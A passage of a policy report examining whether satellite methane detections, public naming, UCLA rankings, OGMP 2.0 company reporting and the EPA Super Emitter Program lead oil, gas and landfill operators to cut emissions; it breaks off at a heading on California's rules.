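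Investors had little reason to press for more. Analysts at VTB Capital, a Moscow investment bank, thought the June leak might hurt sentiment towards Gazprom's shares, but calculated it equalled only 0.1% of the company's total pollution in 2019.

In Bangladesh the source was harder to identify. Early in 2021, Kayrros found that the 12 highest methane emission rates satellites had detected that year were all over Bangladesh. The environment minister said that most of the gas probably came from rice paddies and some from landfills, according to The Business Standard's *Mysterious plumes of methane gas appear over Bangladesh*. GHGSat then used higher-resolution satellite data to trace one source to the Matuail landfill in Dhaka, and estimated that the site was releasing 4 tonnes of methane per hour. City authorities and local experts called this "unbelievable", according to The Business Standard's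 *Matuail landfill emits 4 tonnes of methane every hour*.

The ministry appointed a ten-member committee to assess the landfill's emissions and suggest how to reduce them. Bloomberg's *Leaking Landfill Contributes to World's Mystery Methane Hotspot* reported that the committee's findings were due within a month. The inquiry probably would not have happened without the coverage, but no public account shows that emissions then fell. Rothschild's *Matuail* describes the site as close to capacity and still taking waste in 2023.

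Journalists sometimes cannot confirm the source of a plume. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) covered three American plumes that Kayrros had detected, including one over central Kansas on 11 August. The pipeline company Energy Transfer declined to comment on the Kansas plume. Several companies owned equipment nearby, including active and abandoned wells, so the source remained uncertain.

An earlier case in Florida, based on data from another company, Bluefield Technologies, shows that publicity can both help and be unfair. About 300 tonnes of methane escaped north of Gainesville in May 2020. Before anyone knew the source, Bloomberg's *No One Is Owning Up to Releasing Cloud of Methane in Florida* (2020) named the owners of a nearby power station, a pipeline and the land at the centre of the plume. Weyerhaeuser, a forestry company, was named only because it owned the land. The state's environment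 department later said that a gas compression facility had vented methane during an emergency shutdown, according to Bloomberg's *Florida Offers Pipeline Clue in Mystery of Giant Methane Leak*.

Bloomberg's *Giant Florida Methane Plume Probed by EPA as Possible Violation* reports that the EPA then opened an investigation into whether the release had broken the Clean Air Act. A private message to the pipeline's owner might have identified the source sooner but probably would not have led to a federal investigation. The coverage doesn't include the outcome.

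### UCLA's rankings

UCLA's researchers hope their lists will "grow public pressure" on the owners of the largest sources, according to Legal Planet's *Methane, Exposed* (2026). The first oil and gas list came out in November 2025. For *Spotlight on the Top 25 Plumes in '25* (2025), UCLA's STOP Methane Project chose the 25 sites with the highest emission rates from more than 1,900 where Tanager-1 or EMIT had recorded plumes that year. The rates ranged from 3.7 to 10 tonnes per hour. Each rate is an average that includes any passes on which the satellite found nothing. The team left out sites that satellites had observed only once and asked readers to report errors.

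The full-year version followed in March 2026, with Turkmenistan having most of the entries. By then the number of sites with plumes had grown to 2,489, according to Down To Earth's *Methane's heavy hitters*. A landfill list came out in April. Its top site, near Buenos Aires, was releasing 7.6 tonnes of methane per hour, and Brazil and Chile had three sites each. Legal Planet also describes a "Dishonorable Mention" for a site in Istanbul, which had the highest average emission rate the team had found.

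The UCLA team returned to Turkey in November 2026 with a ranking of the country's landfills, published just before Turkey hosted the COP31 climate conference, where waste was a central theme (Escudero 2026, *The Methane Emergency Is Not a False Alarm*). The timing was good because the hosts had just said publicly that they cared about waste. It is too early to expect much construction work at the landfills.

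There seems to be no public report of an operator or government attributing a repair to any of these lists. Crews in Turkmenistan stopped three leaks in February and March 2026, after the first list appeared, but UNEP's alerts are a more direct explanation. The absence of reports is only weak evidence that the lists had no effect, since operators rarely announce repairs and few people have looked for them.

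Checking whether emissions fell at listed sites would not show whether the list had an effect either. Suppose 100 sites each release 4 tonnes per hour, and analysts estimate each site's rate by averaging two passes, with a typical error of 40% per pass. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is about 28%, and the highest of the 100 estimates would be around 6.8 tonnes per hour by chance alone. The next year's estimate for that site would probably be close to 4, an apparent fall of about 41% without any repair. A fair test would compare the sites on the list with sites that only just missed it.

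A separate list of American sites is better suited to public pressure. UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025* (2026) includes only sites where satellites detected methane at least three times and on at least half of their passes. Seven of the ten are in Texas. An operator can't easily dismiss repeated detections as a single maintenance job, and a persistent source is less likely to stop by itself.

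### Public and private complaints in China

Press stories and rankings have no control group, so they can't show what would have happened without the publicity. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) solved this problem for other pollutants with a randomised experiment on 24,620 industrial plants that produce more than 75% of China's industrial air and water pollution. Meters at each plant record its pollution every hour, and the government publishes the readings.

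From May to December 2020, the researchers checked every day which plants had exceeded their legal limits. Volunteers then complained or stayed silent, depending on the plant's randomly assigned group. The public and private complaints had nearly identical wording.

| Group | Share of plants | What volunteers did after a violation | Daily violations, compared with control | Sulphur dioxide concentration, compared with control |
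|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1/7 | Nothing | – | – |
| Private | 5/7 | Contacted the regulator, the plant or both in private | 24% lower | Slightly lower, not statistically significant |
| Public | 1/7 | Posted on Weibo, a social media site, and tagged the regulator | 62% lower | 12% lower |

Plants in the control group broke a limit on 0.94% of days, or about 3.4 days a year. At the rates in the table, private complaints would reduce that to 2.6 days and public complaints to 1.3.

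The researchers also made a random half of the Weibo posts more visible by paying a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to each. Posts otherwise received less than one on average. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the boosted posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Officials had told the researchers that several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs after pollution caused unrest. In the 2024 *American Economic Review* version, Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints seem to make regulators worry more about unrest and less about economic growth.

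To test whether regulators achieved this by neglecting other plants, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the control group did no worse in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the air there was 3.5% lower, though this result was only marginally significant. The complaints appear to have increased total enforcement.

This is strong evidence that publicity can change what polluters do, but the effect would probably be smaller for methane. Most of the large Chinese plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already had pollution controls and sometimes switched them off to save money. They could comply by switching the controls back on, whereas an operator with a methane leak may have to dig up a pipeline. The Chinese plants had also broken legal limits, while many methane releases are lawful. People who live near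 a factory breathe its sulphur dioxide, so they have a reason to complain. Methane is invisible and does most of its harm through the climate, so a leak in a desert is unlikely to cause unrest.

The most important difference between the Chinese experiment and California's methane notices is what the recipients already knew. Chinese regulators received the meter readings automatically and learned almost nothing new from a private complaint, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of pressure rather than information. In California, operators often first learned of leaks from the notices. Private notice is therefore probably much more useful for methane than it was in the experiment. Publicity should add most where an operator already knows about a leak and hasn't fixed it.

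The experiment also gives a reason to check apparent violations before publishing them. The raw data contained 12,596, but the researchers counted only 5,366 after checking. Part of the drop came from merging violations on consecutive days, and the rest came from false alarms, such as high meter readings after a plant had stopped production. Twelve graduate students spent four or five hours a day finding the false alarms. Automatically posting every apparent violation would have wrongly accused many plants, even though the meters were on the plants' own chimneys and pipes.

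### Air monitors at US embassies

Another study looked at what happens when an outsider publishes information that local people didn't have. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings from its own air monitor, and the State Department later added monitors at other embassies. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) measured the effect using satellite estimates of fine particles in the air over 466 cities, 50 of which had embassy monitors.

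Hasan and Myllyvirta report in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that the embassy monitors contributed to a fall of 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particle levels. The study estimated that this fall avoided at least 303 premature deaths in the median city in 2019. The State Department also saved money, because the extra pay it gives diplomats for living in polluted cities fell by about $34,000 a year at the median embassy, while a monitor cost less than $10,000 a year.

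The embassy study is weaker evidence of cause than the Chinese experiment because the State Department did not choose cities at random. It may have installed monitors where pollution was already attracting attention and officials were about to act. The study is also less comparable to methane monitoring in one way, because an embassy monitor measures a whole city's air without identifying which companies polluted it. This makes it more like MethaneSAT's regional totals than a notice about a leaking pipe.

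China's reaction resembles some reactions to methane data. The government first told the embassy that publishing the readings was illegal, according to Grist's *How the U.S. Embassy Used Twitter to Clear China's Air*. By the start of 2013 it had set up about 500 monitoring stations of its own in more than 70 cities. So an angry denial doesn't mean that publication has failed, although the new network came more than four years after the first tweet.

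The embassy programme also shows that publicity depends on continued funding. The State Department stopped sharing the data in March 2025, citing a lack of funds. Hasan and Myllyvirta count six countries that lost all access to air quality monitoring. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a World Health Organization journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper because readers could no longer get the raw data.

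Nobody has yet run a similar experiment with methane plumes. The nearest project is a planned global trial of air pollution alerts based on satellite data. In a pilot, researchers at the University of Chicago sent daily alerts to influential social media users in five cities, including Kolkata and Kigali. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) reports about 70,000 views in the first month but no results yet on pollution. The pilot's data have a resolution of about 40 km, so the alerts can't identify individual factories. The project is also meant to compare public and private notifications, according to IGC's *Empowering environmental governance with satellite data* (2025).

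A similar experiment would be feasible for methane. UNEP could publicise a random half of the leaks that operators hadn't stopped by day 30, and only post the others on its website, as it does now. If 10% of the leaks without publicity later stopped and publicity raised that to 20%, about 200 leaks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UNEP alerted governments to more than 1,000 sources in a year, so it could probably find enough leaks.

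### The argument over naming

Publicly naming an operator is most useful when the people who receive a private notice have no reason to act on it. A regulator that wants to protect a state company may find a newspaper report harder to ignore than an email. Publication also lets outsiders check both the claim and the monitor that made it. After Kayrros's findings on Bangladesh appeared, GHGSat traced one of the sources to a particular landfill. Outsiders also need published data to find out whether a reported repair lasted.

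The argument for private notice is strongest when an operator is willing to repair a leak but doesn't know about it. According to Carbon Mapper, SoCalGas, a large Californian gas utility, repaired about five pipeline leaks and a valve after receiving notices based on aircraft data. CARB (2024) reports that oil and gas operators in California's flight programme usually acted within a day or two. Publicity could hardly have made them much faster, and it might have slowed them down if lawyers had insisted on reviewing every reply.

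Private notice also limits the damage when the monitor is wrong. If analysts identify the right operator 95% of the time and publish a list of 25 sites with the operators' names, they have a 72% chance of naming at least one wrong company. Even at 99% accuracy, the chance is 22%. A company can correct a private email without much harm, whereas a correction to a news story may reach fewer people than the original.

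Notifying the operator privately and waiting a few weeks before publishing keeps most of the advantages of both private notice and public naming. Operators in California typically repaired leaks within two weeks of detection, so a cooperative operator would usually have time to stop the leak, or show that it belonged to someone else, before publication on day 30. An uncooperative operator would know that the detection was about to become public. The delay does little good if nobody reads the website, so monitors should probably save press stories and rankings for persistent sources whose owners have ignored earlier notices.

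Publishing sooner may be justified when a leak is dangerous or extremely large. A source that releases 100 tonnes per hour would emit 72,000 tonnes in 30 days.

Antoine Halff, who co-founded Kayrros, told Colman and colleagues that some companies had pushed back against what they saw as naming and shaming. He also said that interest in certifying gas as having low methane emissions seemed to be fading, which he linked to uncertain markets and worries about energy security. The pushback suggests that publicity hurts companies, since they would otherwise have little reason to resist it. But it doesn't show that publicity reduces emissions, because an embarrassed company can lobby for weaker rules instead of repairing its equipment.

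Halff is well placed to know what companies think, but Kayrros also has a commercial interest in the question. Energy Aspects (2026), a market data company, announced in May that it had completed its purchase of Kayrros, which now also monitors American data centres. Press coverage of a huge leak is good advertising for Kayrros's data, but an oil company may not want to buy data from a firm that has just embarrassed it. There is no evidence that Kayrros has held back a finding to protect a client. Still, outsiders can't tell which plumes a private company has found and chosen not to publish, so a public record of super-emitters shouldn't depend on company press releases.

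## What companies report about themselves: the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0

Oil and gas companies can measure leaks at their own sites that are far too small for a satellite to detect. More than 160 of them now report their emissions to UNEP through the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), a voluntary programme that UNEP launched in 2020 with the European Commission and a group of companies. Some members have cut emissions after measuring them. But the total that members report is much smaller than their share of world production would suggest, and it is probably too low. Satellites seem to have played only a small part in persuading companies to measure.

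### One compressor station at five levels

OGMP 2.0 grades each emissions figure by how the company produced it. Levels 1 to 3 rely on generic emission factors, while Levels 4 and 5 rely on measurements or detailed engineering calculations. Training slides from OGMP 2.0 (2025) explain the formula for each level. The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical station with four compressors that push gas along a pipeline.

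| Level | How the operator gets the figure | Tonnes of methane a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas handled × average emissions per cubic metre in that country | 600 |
| 2 | The same total, split by standard percentages into leaks (270), venting (210) and unburned fuel (120) | 600 |
| 3 | 4 compressors × 8,000 hours × a standard 5 kg per hour (160), plus standard figures for other equipment (240) | 400 |
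| 4 | Measured rates of 3, 3, 3 and 15 kg per hour × 8,000 hours (192), plus measurements of other equipment (228) | 420 |
| 5 | The Level 4 total, checked against a measurement of the whole site | 660 |

The Level 3 and Level 4 totals are almost the same, but the operator learns only at Level 4 that one compressor releases more than the other three combined.

At Level 5, an aircraft, drone or vehicle measures the station's total methane emissions, and the operator reconciles the result with its equipment list. Suppose the list gives 420 tonnes a year, but several flights give an average of 75 kg per hour, or about 660 tonnes a year. If the typical error is 60 tonnes for the list and 80 for the flights, the typical error in the difference is √(60² + 80²), or 100 tonnes. A gap of 240 tonnes is unlikely to be chance, so the operator should look for a missing source, such as a vent valve stuck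 open where crews can't reach it. If the flights had given 480 tonnes, the gap could easily be measurement error. The operator could then report an average weighted toward the more precise figure, or about 440 tonnes.

The flights cover only a few hours of the year. If the valve was stuck for a month, it released 20 tonnes, not 240. EDF's *Leveling Up 2025* (2025) notes that Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company, has had trouble reconciling short measurements with annual totals.

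Companies can measure a representative sample of sites and apply the results to similar ones. They don't have to go through the levels in order, and can measure whole sites at any time, according to OGMP 2.0's *Use of Site-level Technology and Acceptable L4 Methods* (2026).

### What Gold Standard status requires

UNEP gives Gold Standard Pathway status to a company that has set a reduction target, submitted data for all its assets in scope and produced a detailed plan to reach Levels 4 and 5. Gold Standard Reporting is for companies that have reached Level 5 within three years for assets they operate and within five years for joint ventures that someone else operates.

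The deadlines apply only to "material" assets, which together account for 95% of a company's emissions. Companies identify these assets by estimating their emissions, so a large unknown leak at a supposedly minor site could escape the requirement. Members can also keep their status without data from joint ventures if they made reasonable efforts to get it, according to the Industrial Decarbonization Network's *A guide to OGMP 2.0 Level 4 and Level 5 reporting*.

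Neither status requires low emissions. When QatarEnergy achieved Gold Standard Reporting in November 2026, Gulf Times' *QatarEnergy earns coveted methane reporting status* (2026) described the company's measurement and plans, but not how much methane it emits.

UNEP checks the reports. It accepted only 35% of the 187 assets that companies submitted at Level 5 in 2024, then 82% of the 289 they submitted in 2025. UNEP credits the improvement to companies' growing experience. Outsiders can check much less, because figures for individual assets are confidential unless the company agrees to publish them. By the 2025 report, 22 companies had agreed, but those assets emitted 18,700 tonnes, less than 1% of the reported total.

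### Who takes part

The October 2026 report covers 163 companies that produce 43% of the world's oil and gas, and 69% of the emissions they report are based on measurements, according to OGMP 2.0. Their reported emissions totalled about 2.5 million tonnes of methane, according to The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull 'emergency brake' on warming* (2026). The total was about the same a year earlier, when there were 153 members.

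A steady reported total doesn't show that emissions were steady, because both the membership and the methods change. In 2024, for example, reported methane from assets that members operated rose 57% while production rose 29%. EDF attributes the difference to newer members with higher reported emissions per barrel.

Participation varies widely between countries. The table compares the October figures with an analysis that OGMP 2.0 (2026) published in March. Both describe participation in 2025, but the March analysis used deliberately conservative estimates and matched them to an outside production database.

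| | Members' share of production (October) | Members' share (March) | Share at Level 5 in 2024 | Expected at Level 5 by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 90% | 93% | 10% | 42% |
| United States | 56% | 50% | 13% | 38% |
| Canada | 16% | 20% | 3% | 14% |

Australia has by far the highest participation of the three, but in 2024 a smaller share of its production had reached Level 5 than in the United States. The October report puts the share of Australian production meeting the highest standard at 21% and projects 61% by 2027. Canadian companies may be measuring for their own regulators instead, so Canada's low participation doesn't prove that they measure badly.

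Several countries with very large emissions are almost absent. Members produce 9% of Turkmenistan's oil and gas and none of Iran's.

### Why the reported total is so low

The IEA attributes roughly 80 million tonnes of methane a year to oil and gas. If members' emissions matched their 43% share of production, they would emit about 34 million tonnes, or 14 times what they report. If both the IEA's estimate and the members' reported total are right, other producers emit about 23 times as much methane per unit of production as members do.

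MethaneSAT's results make the total look doubtful too. By its estimate, oil and gas operations in the Permian basin alone emit about 3.6 million tonnes a year, which is more than the members report for their operations worldwide. Chevron and EOG, two of the basin's largest producers, are both members.

Joint ventures explain some of the gap. Oil companies often own part of a field that another company runs, and OGMP 2.0's *Venture Engagement Guidance* (2026) lists contractual, legal and financial barriers to getting the field's data. But there is still a tenfold gap when only the assets that members operate are counted. In 2024, reporting members operated 26% of world production, according to EDF, and about 80% of their reported emissions, or 2 million tonnes, came from assets they operated. At the world average emission rate, that production would emit about 21 million tonnes.

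Members are probably cleaner than average. A much higher proportion of their assets are offshore, and offshore assets generally emit less. Assets at Level 5 produced 7% of the world's oil and gas in 2024 and reported about 500,000 tonnes of methane. Per unit of energy, that is 10 to 20 times less than OGMP 2.0 estimates for the industry as a whole. Level 5 data are the partnership's best, so the low emissions can't simply result from generic emission factors. But companies may well have started with their best-run sites, whose emissions are a poor guide to those of an old onshore field.

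There is also good evidence of undercounting. When the American producer Devon moved to Level 5, with regular surveys by aircraft, its reported emissions rose by 309%. Those of Cheniere, which exports liquefied natural gas (LNG), rose by 379%, and as much as 58% of its emissions came from places that ground crews with cameras couldn't reach. But UNEP found that site surveys sometimes confirmed a company's Level 4 figures, and that large discrepancies were more common at onshore production sites and gathering facilities.

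Reported emissions per barrel fall as companies move from Level 2 to Level 4, then rise at Level 5, a pattern EDF calls a "u-curve". A company that stops at Level 4 may therefore appear to have cut its emissions when it has only missed some of them.

But even undercounting on Devon's scale wouldn't explain the whole gap. If the 2 million tonnes that had not reached Level 5 in 2024 were 309% higher, the members' total would be about 8.7 million tonnes, a quarter of their proportional share. To explain the rest, members would have to emit methane at about a quarter of the world average rate, which seems possible for a group with many offshore and LNG operations. Devon is an extreme case, though, and the IEA's own total is uncertain.

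The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of cleaner assets and undercounting, with joint ventures making the undercounting worse. UNEP acknowledges a "substantial gap" between members' reports and scientific studies. Nobody outside UNEP can say how much each cause contributes, because most data for individual assets remain confidential.

### What members found and fixed

Several companies found emissions they could reduce once they had measured them. In the table, the achieved cuts are the companies' own claims.

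| Company | What it found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, Australia | Three turbines caused 70% of one facility's methane | Potential cut of 700 tonnes a year |
| ADNOC, United Arab Emirates | Loading crude oil onto tankers released methane | Opportunity to recover the gas before loading |
| Jonah, United States | Waste-gas burners emitted more than it had estimated | Opportunity to improve combustion by reducing air flow |
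| XP, Romania | Most emissions came from draining equipment by hand | Automated the work in 2024 and cut emissions by 50% |
| Italgas, Italy | Leaks across its distribution network | Over 40% fewer leaks since 2020 |
| Cheniere, United States | Intermittent releases from flares, valves and compressors | 69% cut from the units that liquefy gas |

Woodside's 700 tonnes would come from changing the minimum load at which staff run the turbines, which should cost little. Operators can easily miss emissions that occur at low load. The example operator in OGMP 2.0's *2025 Asset One Pager* (2026), a sample form for companies, tests engine exhaust only at full load and lists this as a source of uncertainty. Such tests would underestimate emissions from an engine that burns its fuel less completely at low load.

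The evidence is strongest for Cheniere's reduction, because the company remeasured the equipment with the same methods after maintenance. Italgas's claim is also fairly persuasive, since it had switched to more sensitive instruments, which would normally find more leaks. Measurement's contribution to the wider decline in emissions from pneumatic devices, which use gas pressure to operate valves, is less clear. Members have replaced many of these devices, but UNEP says regulations are driving the change.

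EDF also found that companies already at Level 5 reported lower emissions per barrel in 2024, and it suggests that regular monitoring improves operations. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because only seven members had reported at least half of their operated production at Level 5 the year before.

A reported cut in emissions can be mostly an accounting change. The Italian company Eni's reported emissions fell by 60% in 2024, but it had stopped counting some joint ventures, as OGMP 2.0's rules required. Without that change, they would have fallen by 5%.

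### Why companies began to measure

The first members are very unlikely to have joined because of satellites, since the partnership began more than two years before UNEP's satellite alerts did. Of the companies on UNEP's 2025 membership list that joined in 2020, all but three are based in Europe. Many run city gas networks or transmission pipelines, where satellites would rarely detect a leak.

Membership grew fastest in 2023, from 85 companies to 120. The satellite alerts and the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter both began that year, while the EU was preparing its methane regulation. The timing alone can't show which of these mattered most.

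The EU has probably had more influence than satellites. The European Commission helped to launch the partnership, and the EU's 2024 methane regulation builds on the partnership's framework and covers imports, so exporters have a commercial reason to report this way. The IEA also concludes that most of the industry appears to be following governments, because voluntary company pledges alone cover less than 10% of world production. But a government can make a pledge without putting much pressure on companies, as Turkmenistan has.

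Asian buyers may have helped too. Members supply around 90% of the LNG that Japan and South Korea import, and a group of buyers there uses OGMP 2.0 data in its annual report. This shows that buyers want the information, though not that any of them has refused gas from a supplier that didn't provide it.

There is less evidence of pressure from investors. Devon ties part of its executives' pay to environmental and safety measures, including methane. But EDF's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) found that a third of the 82 companies that had promised to cut methane had not supported the promise with public data, which suggests that many investors tolerate this lack of disclosure. The 2026 edition found that companies' plans were doing little to reduce actual emissions, according to *Выбросы на ветер* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

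Once a company joins, UNEP uses satellite data to help check its reports. One member, the Malaysian company PETRONAS, worked with its joint-venture partners to reduce flare emissions that satellites had detected. But the whole-site surveys for Level 5 reporting mostly use aircraft, drones and vehicles.

### Certified gas

Some buyers go beyond asking for data and look for gas certified as low-emission. An outside assessor grades a producer's methane performance, and the producer can try to charge more for its gas. Companies certified about 320 billion cubic metres in 2024, roughly 7.5% of world gas production, mostly in North America, according to Earthworks' *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*.

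The main evidence that interest is fading is the remark by Antoine Halff of Kayrros. Industrial Decarbonization Network's *2026 Methane Mitigation* (2026), a promotional report from a conference organiser, instead describes a "growing market". Halff is more credible on this point because Kayrros would benefit from strong demand, but his remark is only one person's impression. Several years of figures on certified volumes and the extra price buyers pay would be much better evidence.

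A decline would matter most in the United States, where producers that don't export to Europe could lose the extra income from certified gas just as the federal government weakens its methane rules.

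## Legal duties to act on outside detections in the United States and the European Union

The Trump administration is weakening federal rules that include the Super Emitter Program, which would have required oil and gas operators across the United States to investigate large leaks detected by outsiders. EPA suspended the programme in 2025, apparently before it had produced any results, and proposed abolishing it in October 2026. A few weeks later, EU negotiators agreed to postpone duties on companies that import fossil fuels. California, by contrast, still requires operators to act on satellite detections. Opponents of the federal and European rules objected mainly on grounds of legal authority, cost and energy supply, and better satellite data could do little to resolve those objections.

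### What the Super Emitter Program required

EPA published the programme on 8 March 2024 as part of a wider rule on oil and gas emissions, according to EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*. Any organisation, including a company, university or nonprofit, could apply to become a certified notifier. It had to use EPA-approved remote-sensing technology and show that its staff had the training and procedures to interpret the data. EPA could remove a notifier that kept making serious errors or broke the law, for example by trespassing.

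The rule set out what would follow a detection.

1. The notifier detects a release of at least 100 kg per hour at or near an oil or gas site. It has 15 days to report this to EPA.
2. EPA checks the report for gaps and obvious errors, then sends it to the operator.
3. The operator begins an investigation within 5 days of receiving EPA's notice and reports the findings within 15, deadlines that Taxpayers for Common Sense's *EPA Finalizes Delays of 2024 Methane Waste Rule* also describes.
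4. If the release is still going on, the operator tells EPA how and when it will stop, then reports again once it has ended.

An operator could investigate by checking maintenance records and flare data, or by sending a crew with a methane camera. An operator with no facility within 50 metres of the reported coordinates only had to say so. OGCI's playbook advises companies to look within 100 metres, so an operator could have complied with the federal rule and still missed a leak that the industry's own advice would have led it to find.

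The process was also slow. Up to 30 days could pass between detection and the operator's report, plus the time EPA took to check the notifier's evidence. A leak of 1 tonne per hour would release 720 tonnes in 30 days. In California's flight programme, by comparison, CARB emailed operators an average of five days after detection. Sending every report through EPA protected companies from careless accusations, but many releases would have ended before operators received the notice.

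The programme did not create a separate duty to repair. An operator that found a leaking valve or an unlit flare had to follow the repair requirements elsewhere in the rule, if they covered that equipment. An operator that failed to investigate or report would have violated the Clean Air Act, even if the emissions themselves were legal. The Act allows civil penalties of more than $120,000 a day.

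### Suspended before anyone could test it

The programme took effect in May 2024, but nobody could send a valid notice until EPA had approved a technology and certified an organisation to use it. There seem to be no published figures for notices sent, faults found or penalties imposed.

On 31 July 2025 EPA (2025) published an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule extended many deadlines and postponed the programme to 22 January 2027. Trihydro, a consultancy, adds in its summary, *EPA Extends Deadlines for Emissions Reduction Rules*, that EPA doesn't have to act before that date on applications to approve remote-sensing technology for the programme. Without an approved technology, no new notifier could start work.

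On the day EPA published the delay, the Environmental Defense Fund and nine other groups asked a federal appeals court to review it (*Petition for Review*, 2025). EPA then took public comments and issued a final rule that December, which left the programme's 18-month extension unchanged (*Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review*, 2025). The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil industry group, praised the final rule (S&P Global, *US EPA extends deadline for oil producers on methane flaring, emission reporting*).

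Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that EPA expected the July delays to waste an additional 3.8 million tons of natural gas. That figure covers all the postponed requirements, and nobody has published a separate estimate for the Super Emitter Program.

Carbon Mapper went on sending its own notices during the suspension, but they carried no federal duty to investigate.

### The case for abolishing the programme

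EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which accompanied the 27 October proposal, gives three reasons for ending the programme. EPA has legal concerns, doubts the programme is necessary, and believes other practices already give operators "timely, actionable information" about large leaks. In an announcement almost three weeks earlier, EPA (2026) also called the programme "not effective".

The fact sheet doesn't explain the legal concerns. Industry groups and several states have argued since the rule's early drafts that the Clean Air Act lets EPA set emission standards but not recruit private organisations as inspectors. Some potential notifiers also campaign against the industry. Supporters reply that notifiers would have had no power over anyone, because EPA would have checked each report and sent the notice itself. That seems a good answer to the charge that EPA handed over its enforcement powers.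 It is less clear that Congress authorised a duty to investigate whenever an outsider reports a plume, and courts may never decide this if EPA abolishes the programme first.

EPA has little basis for calling the programme ineffective, because it suspended the programme before there were results to judge. The closest evidence is from California, where operators found and stopped a previously unknown leak after 40% of CARB's notices. Federal notices might have been less effective, because they would have arrived later and gone to operators in states with weaker methane rules. But that is a reason to test the programme or speed it up rather than suspend it.

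The argument that operators already have enough information is stronger, because large producers fly their own surveys and Carbon Mapper notifies operators for free. But information alone often hasn't been enough. Some Permian sites kept emitting after Carbon Mapper published its data, and operators answered CARB far more often than Carbon Mapper, probably because CARB regulates them. A federal notice would have carried similar authority, along with a legal duty to respond.

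EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save $45 billion and lead to 210 million more barrels of oil and 1.4 trillion more cubic feet of gas. It doesn't say how much of this comes from ending the Super Emitter Program. The share is probably small, because an operator would have paid nothing until someone reported a large leak at its site.

Even the full proposal would probably affect fuel prices only slightly. The extra output, 210 million barrels of oil and 1.4 trillion cubic feet of gas, equals about 16 days of US oil production and 13 days of US gas production at current rates. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) covers 2027 to 2050, so this output appears to be spread over more than two decades. The analysis also projects that emissions would increase over that period.

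Most of the savings probably come from other parts of the proposal. EPA would allow more flaring of gas from oil wells and set separate standards for either low-producing or conventional wells. It says that 79% of the country's 990,000 oil and gas wells are low-producing, that many belong to families, and that the 2024 rule would have forced some to close. That concern is reasonable, because an inspection costs about the same whether a well earns a little or a lot.

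But the evidence for regulation is also strongest for low-producing wells. *EPA to Loosen Methane Rules, Boosting Pollution From Oil and Gas Wells* (Cuadros, 2026) reports that they supply 6% of US oil and gas and release roughly half of the industry's methane. MethaneSAT found a similar pattern in eight US basins. Critics told Cuadros that looser rules would increase pollution considerably and do little for energy production. He also reports that a former lobbyist for Hilcorp, a company known for buying such wells, now holds a top post at EPA. Small producers' groups have gained unusual influence, though the appointment doesn't show that the lobbyist wrote the proposal.

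The Environmental Defense Fund says in its *Statement* that the plans would give companies "a free pass" to pollute and would waste American energy. The second charge is harder for EPA to dismiss because EPA itself justifies the proposal as a way to produce more gas.

As of 5 December 2026, the programme is still law but is suspended. Comments on EPA's proposal to abolish it are now due by 18 December, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA extends comment period on oil and gas proposal by two days* (2026). The suspension ends 35 days later. Operators' duties will then return unless EPA has considered the comments and issued a final rule, or has postponed the programme again. Even if the duties did return, there would be no new notices until EPA had approved technologies and certified notifiers, which it does not want to do.

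EPA can't easily abolish every federal methane rule for oil and gas. The first Trump administration tried in 2020, and Congress overturned the attempt under a law that also bars EPA from issuing a similar rule without new legislation. E&E News' *The awkward exception in EPA’s climate repeal* quotes an American Petroleum Institute official saying the group still supports "smart, effective federal regulation" of methane. But neither the law nor the group's support protects the Super Emitter Program, because EPA could drop it and keep other methane standards.

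### The loss of the fee and the company reports

A 2022 US law would also have charged large oil and gas facilities $900 for each tonne of methane they emitted above a set level in 2024, rising to $1,500 for emissions from 2026 onwards. Suppose a pipeline already above its threshold leaked 7 tonnes per hour for a week. The operator would lose about $300,000 of gas, at the price implied by Carbon Mapper's figures, and owe almost $1.8 million in fees at the 2026 rate. The fee would have given operators a much stronger financial reason to respond quickly.

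In March 2025 President Trump signed a resolution that cancelled the rule for collecting the fee, and in July he signed a law that postponed the fee so that it first applies to emissions in 2034, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026).

The administration also wants to end most of the reporting on which the fee depended. Since 2010, large emitters have had to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to EPA each year. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (September 2025) proposed removing the requirement for 46 categories of emitter and suspending most oil and gas reporting until 2034. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, puts the number of emitters affected at about 8,200. EPA later moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions to 30 October 2026, by which time it expected to have finalised the repeal.

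This would make satellite data harder to use against a company or a regulator. Senator Whitehouse's letters to Permian producers relied on the gap between MethaneSAT's measurements and EPA's inventory. Without company reports, a satellite could still show that a basin emitted 400 tonnes per hour, but there would be no recent official figure to compare it with. Reports built on standard emission factors can be badly wrong, but they commit a company to a number that others can check.

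Many oil companies publicly urged EPA to keep the reporting system rather than repeal it, but the industry also lobbied for more than a year to weaken its methane section, according to Resilience's *Inside the struggle to dismantle America’s greenhouse gas data* (2026). That section, Subpart W, had become stricter under President Biden, and companies feared it would make them disclose much higher emissions. These positions are compatible, since a company may want an official figure to show investors and foreign customers but still prefer a calculation that keeps the figure low.

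### California's duty to inspect and repair

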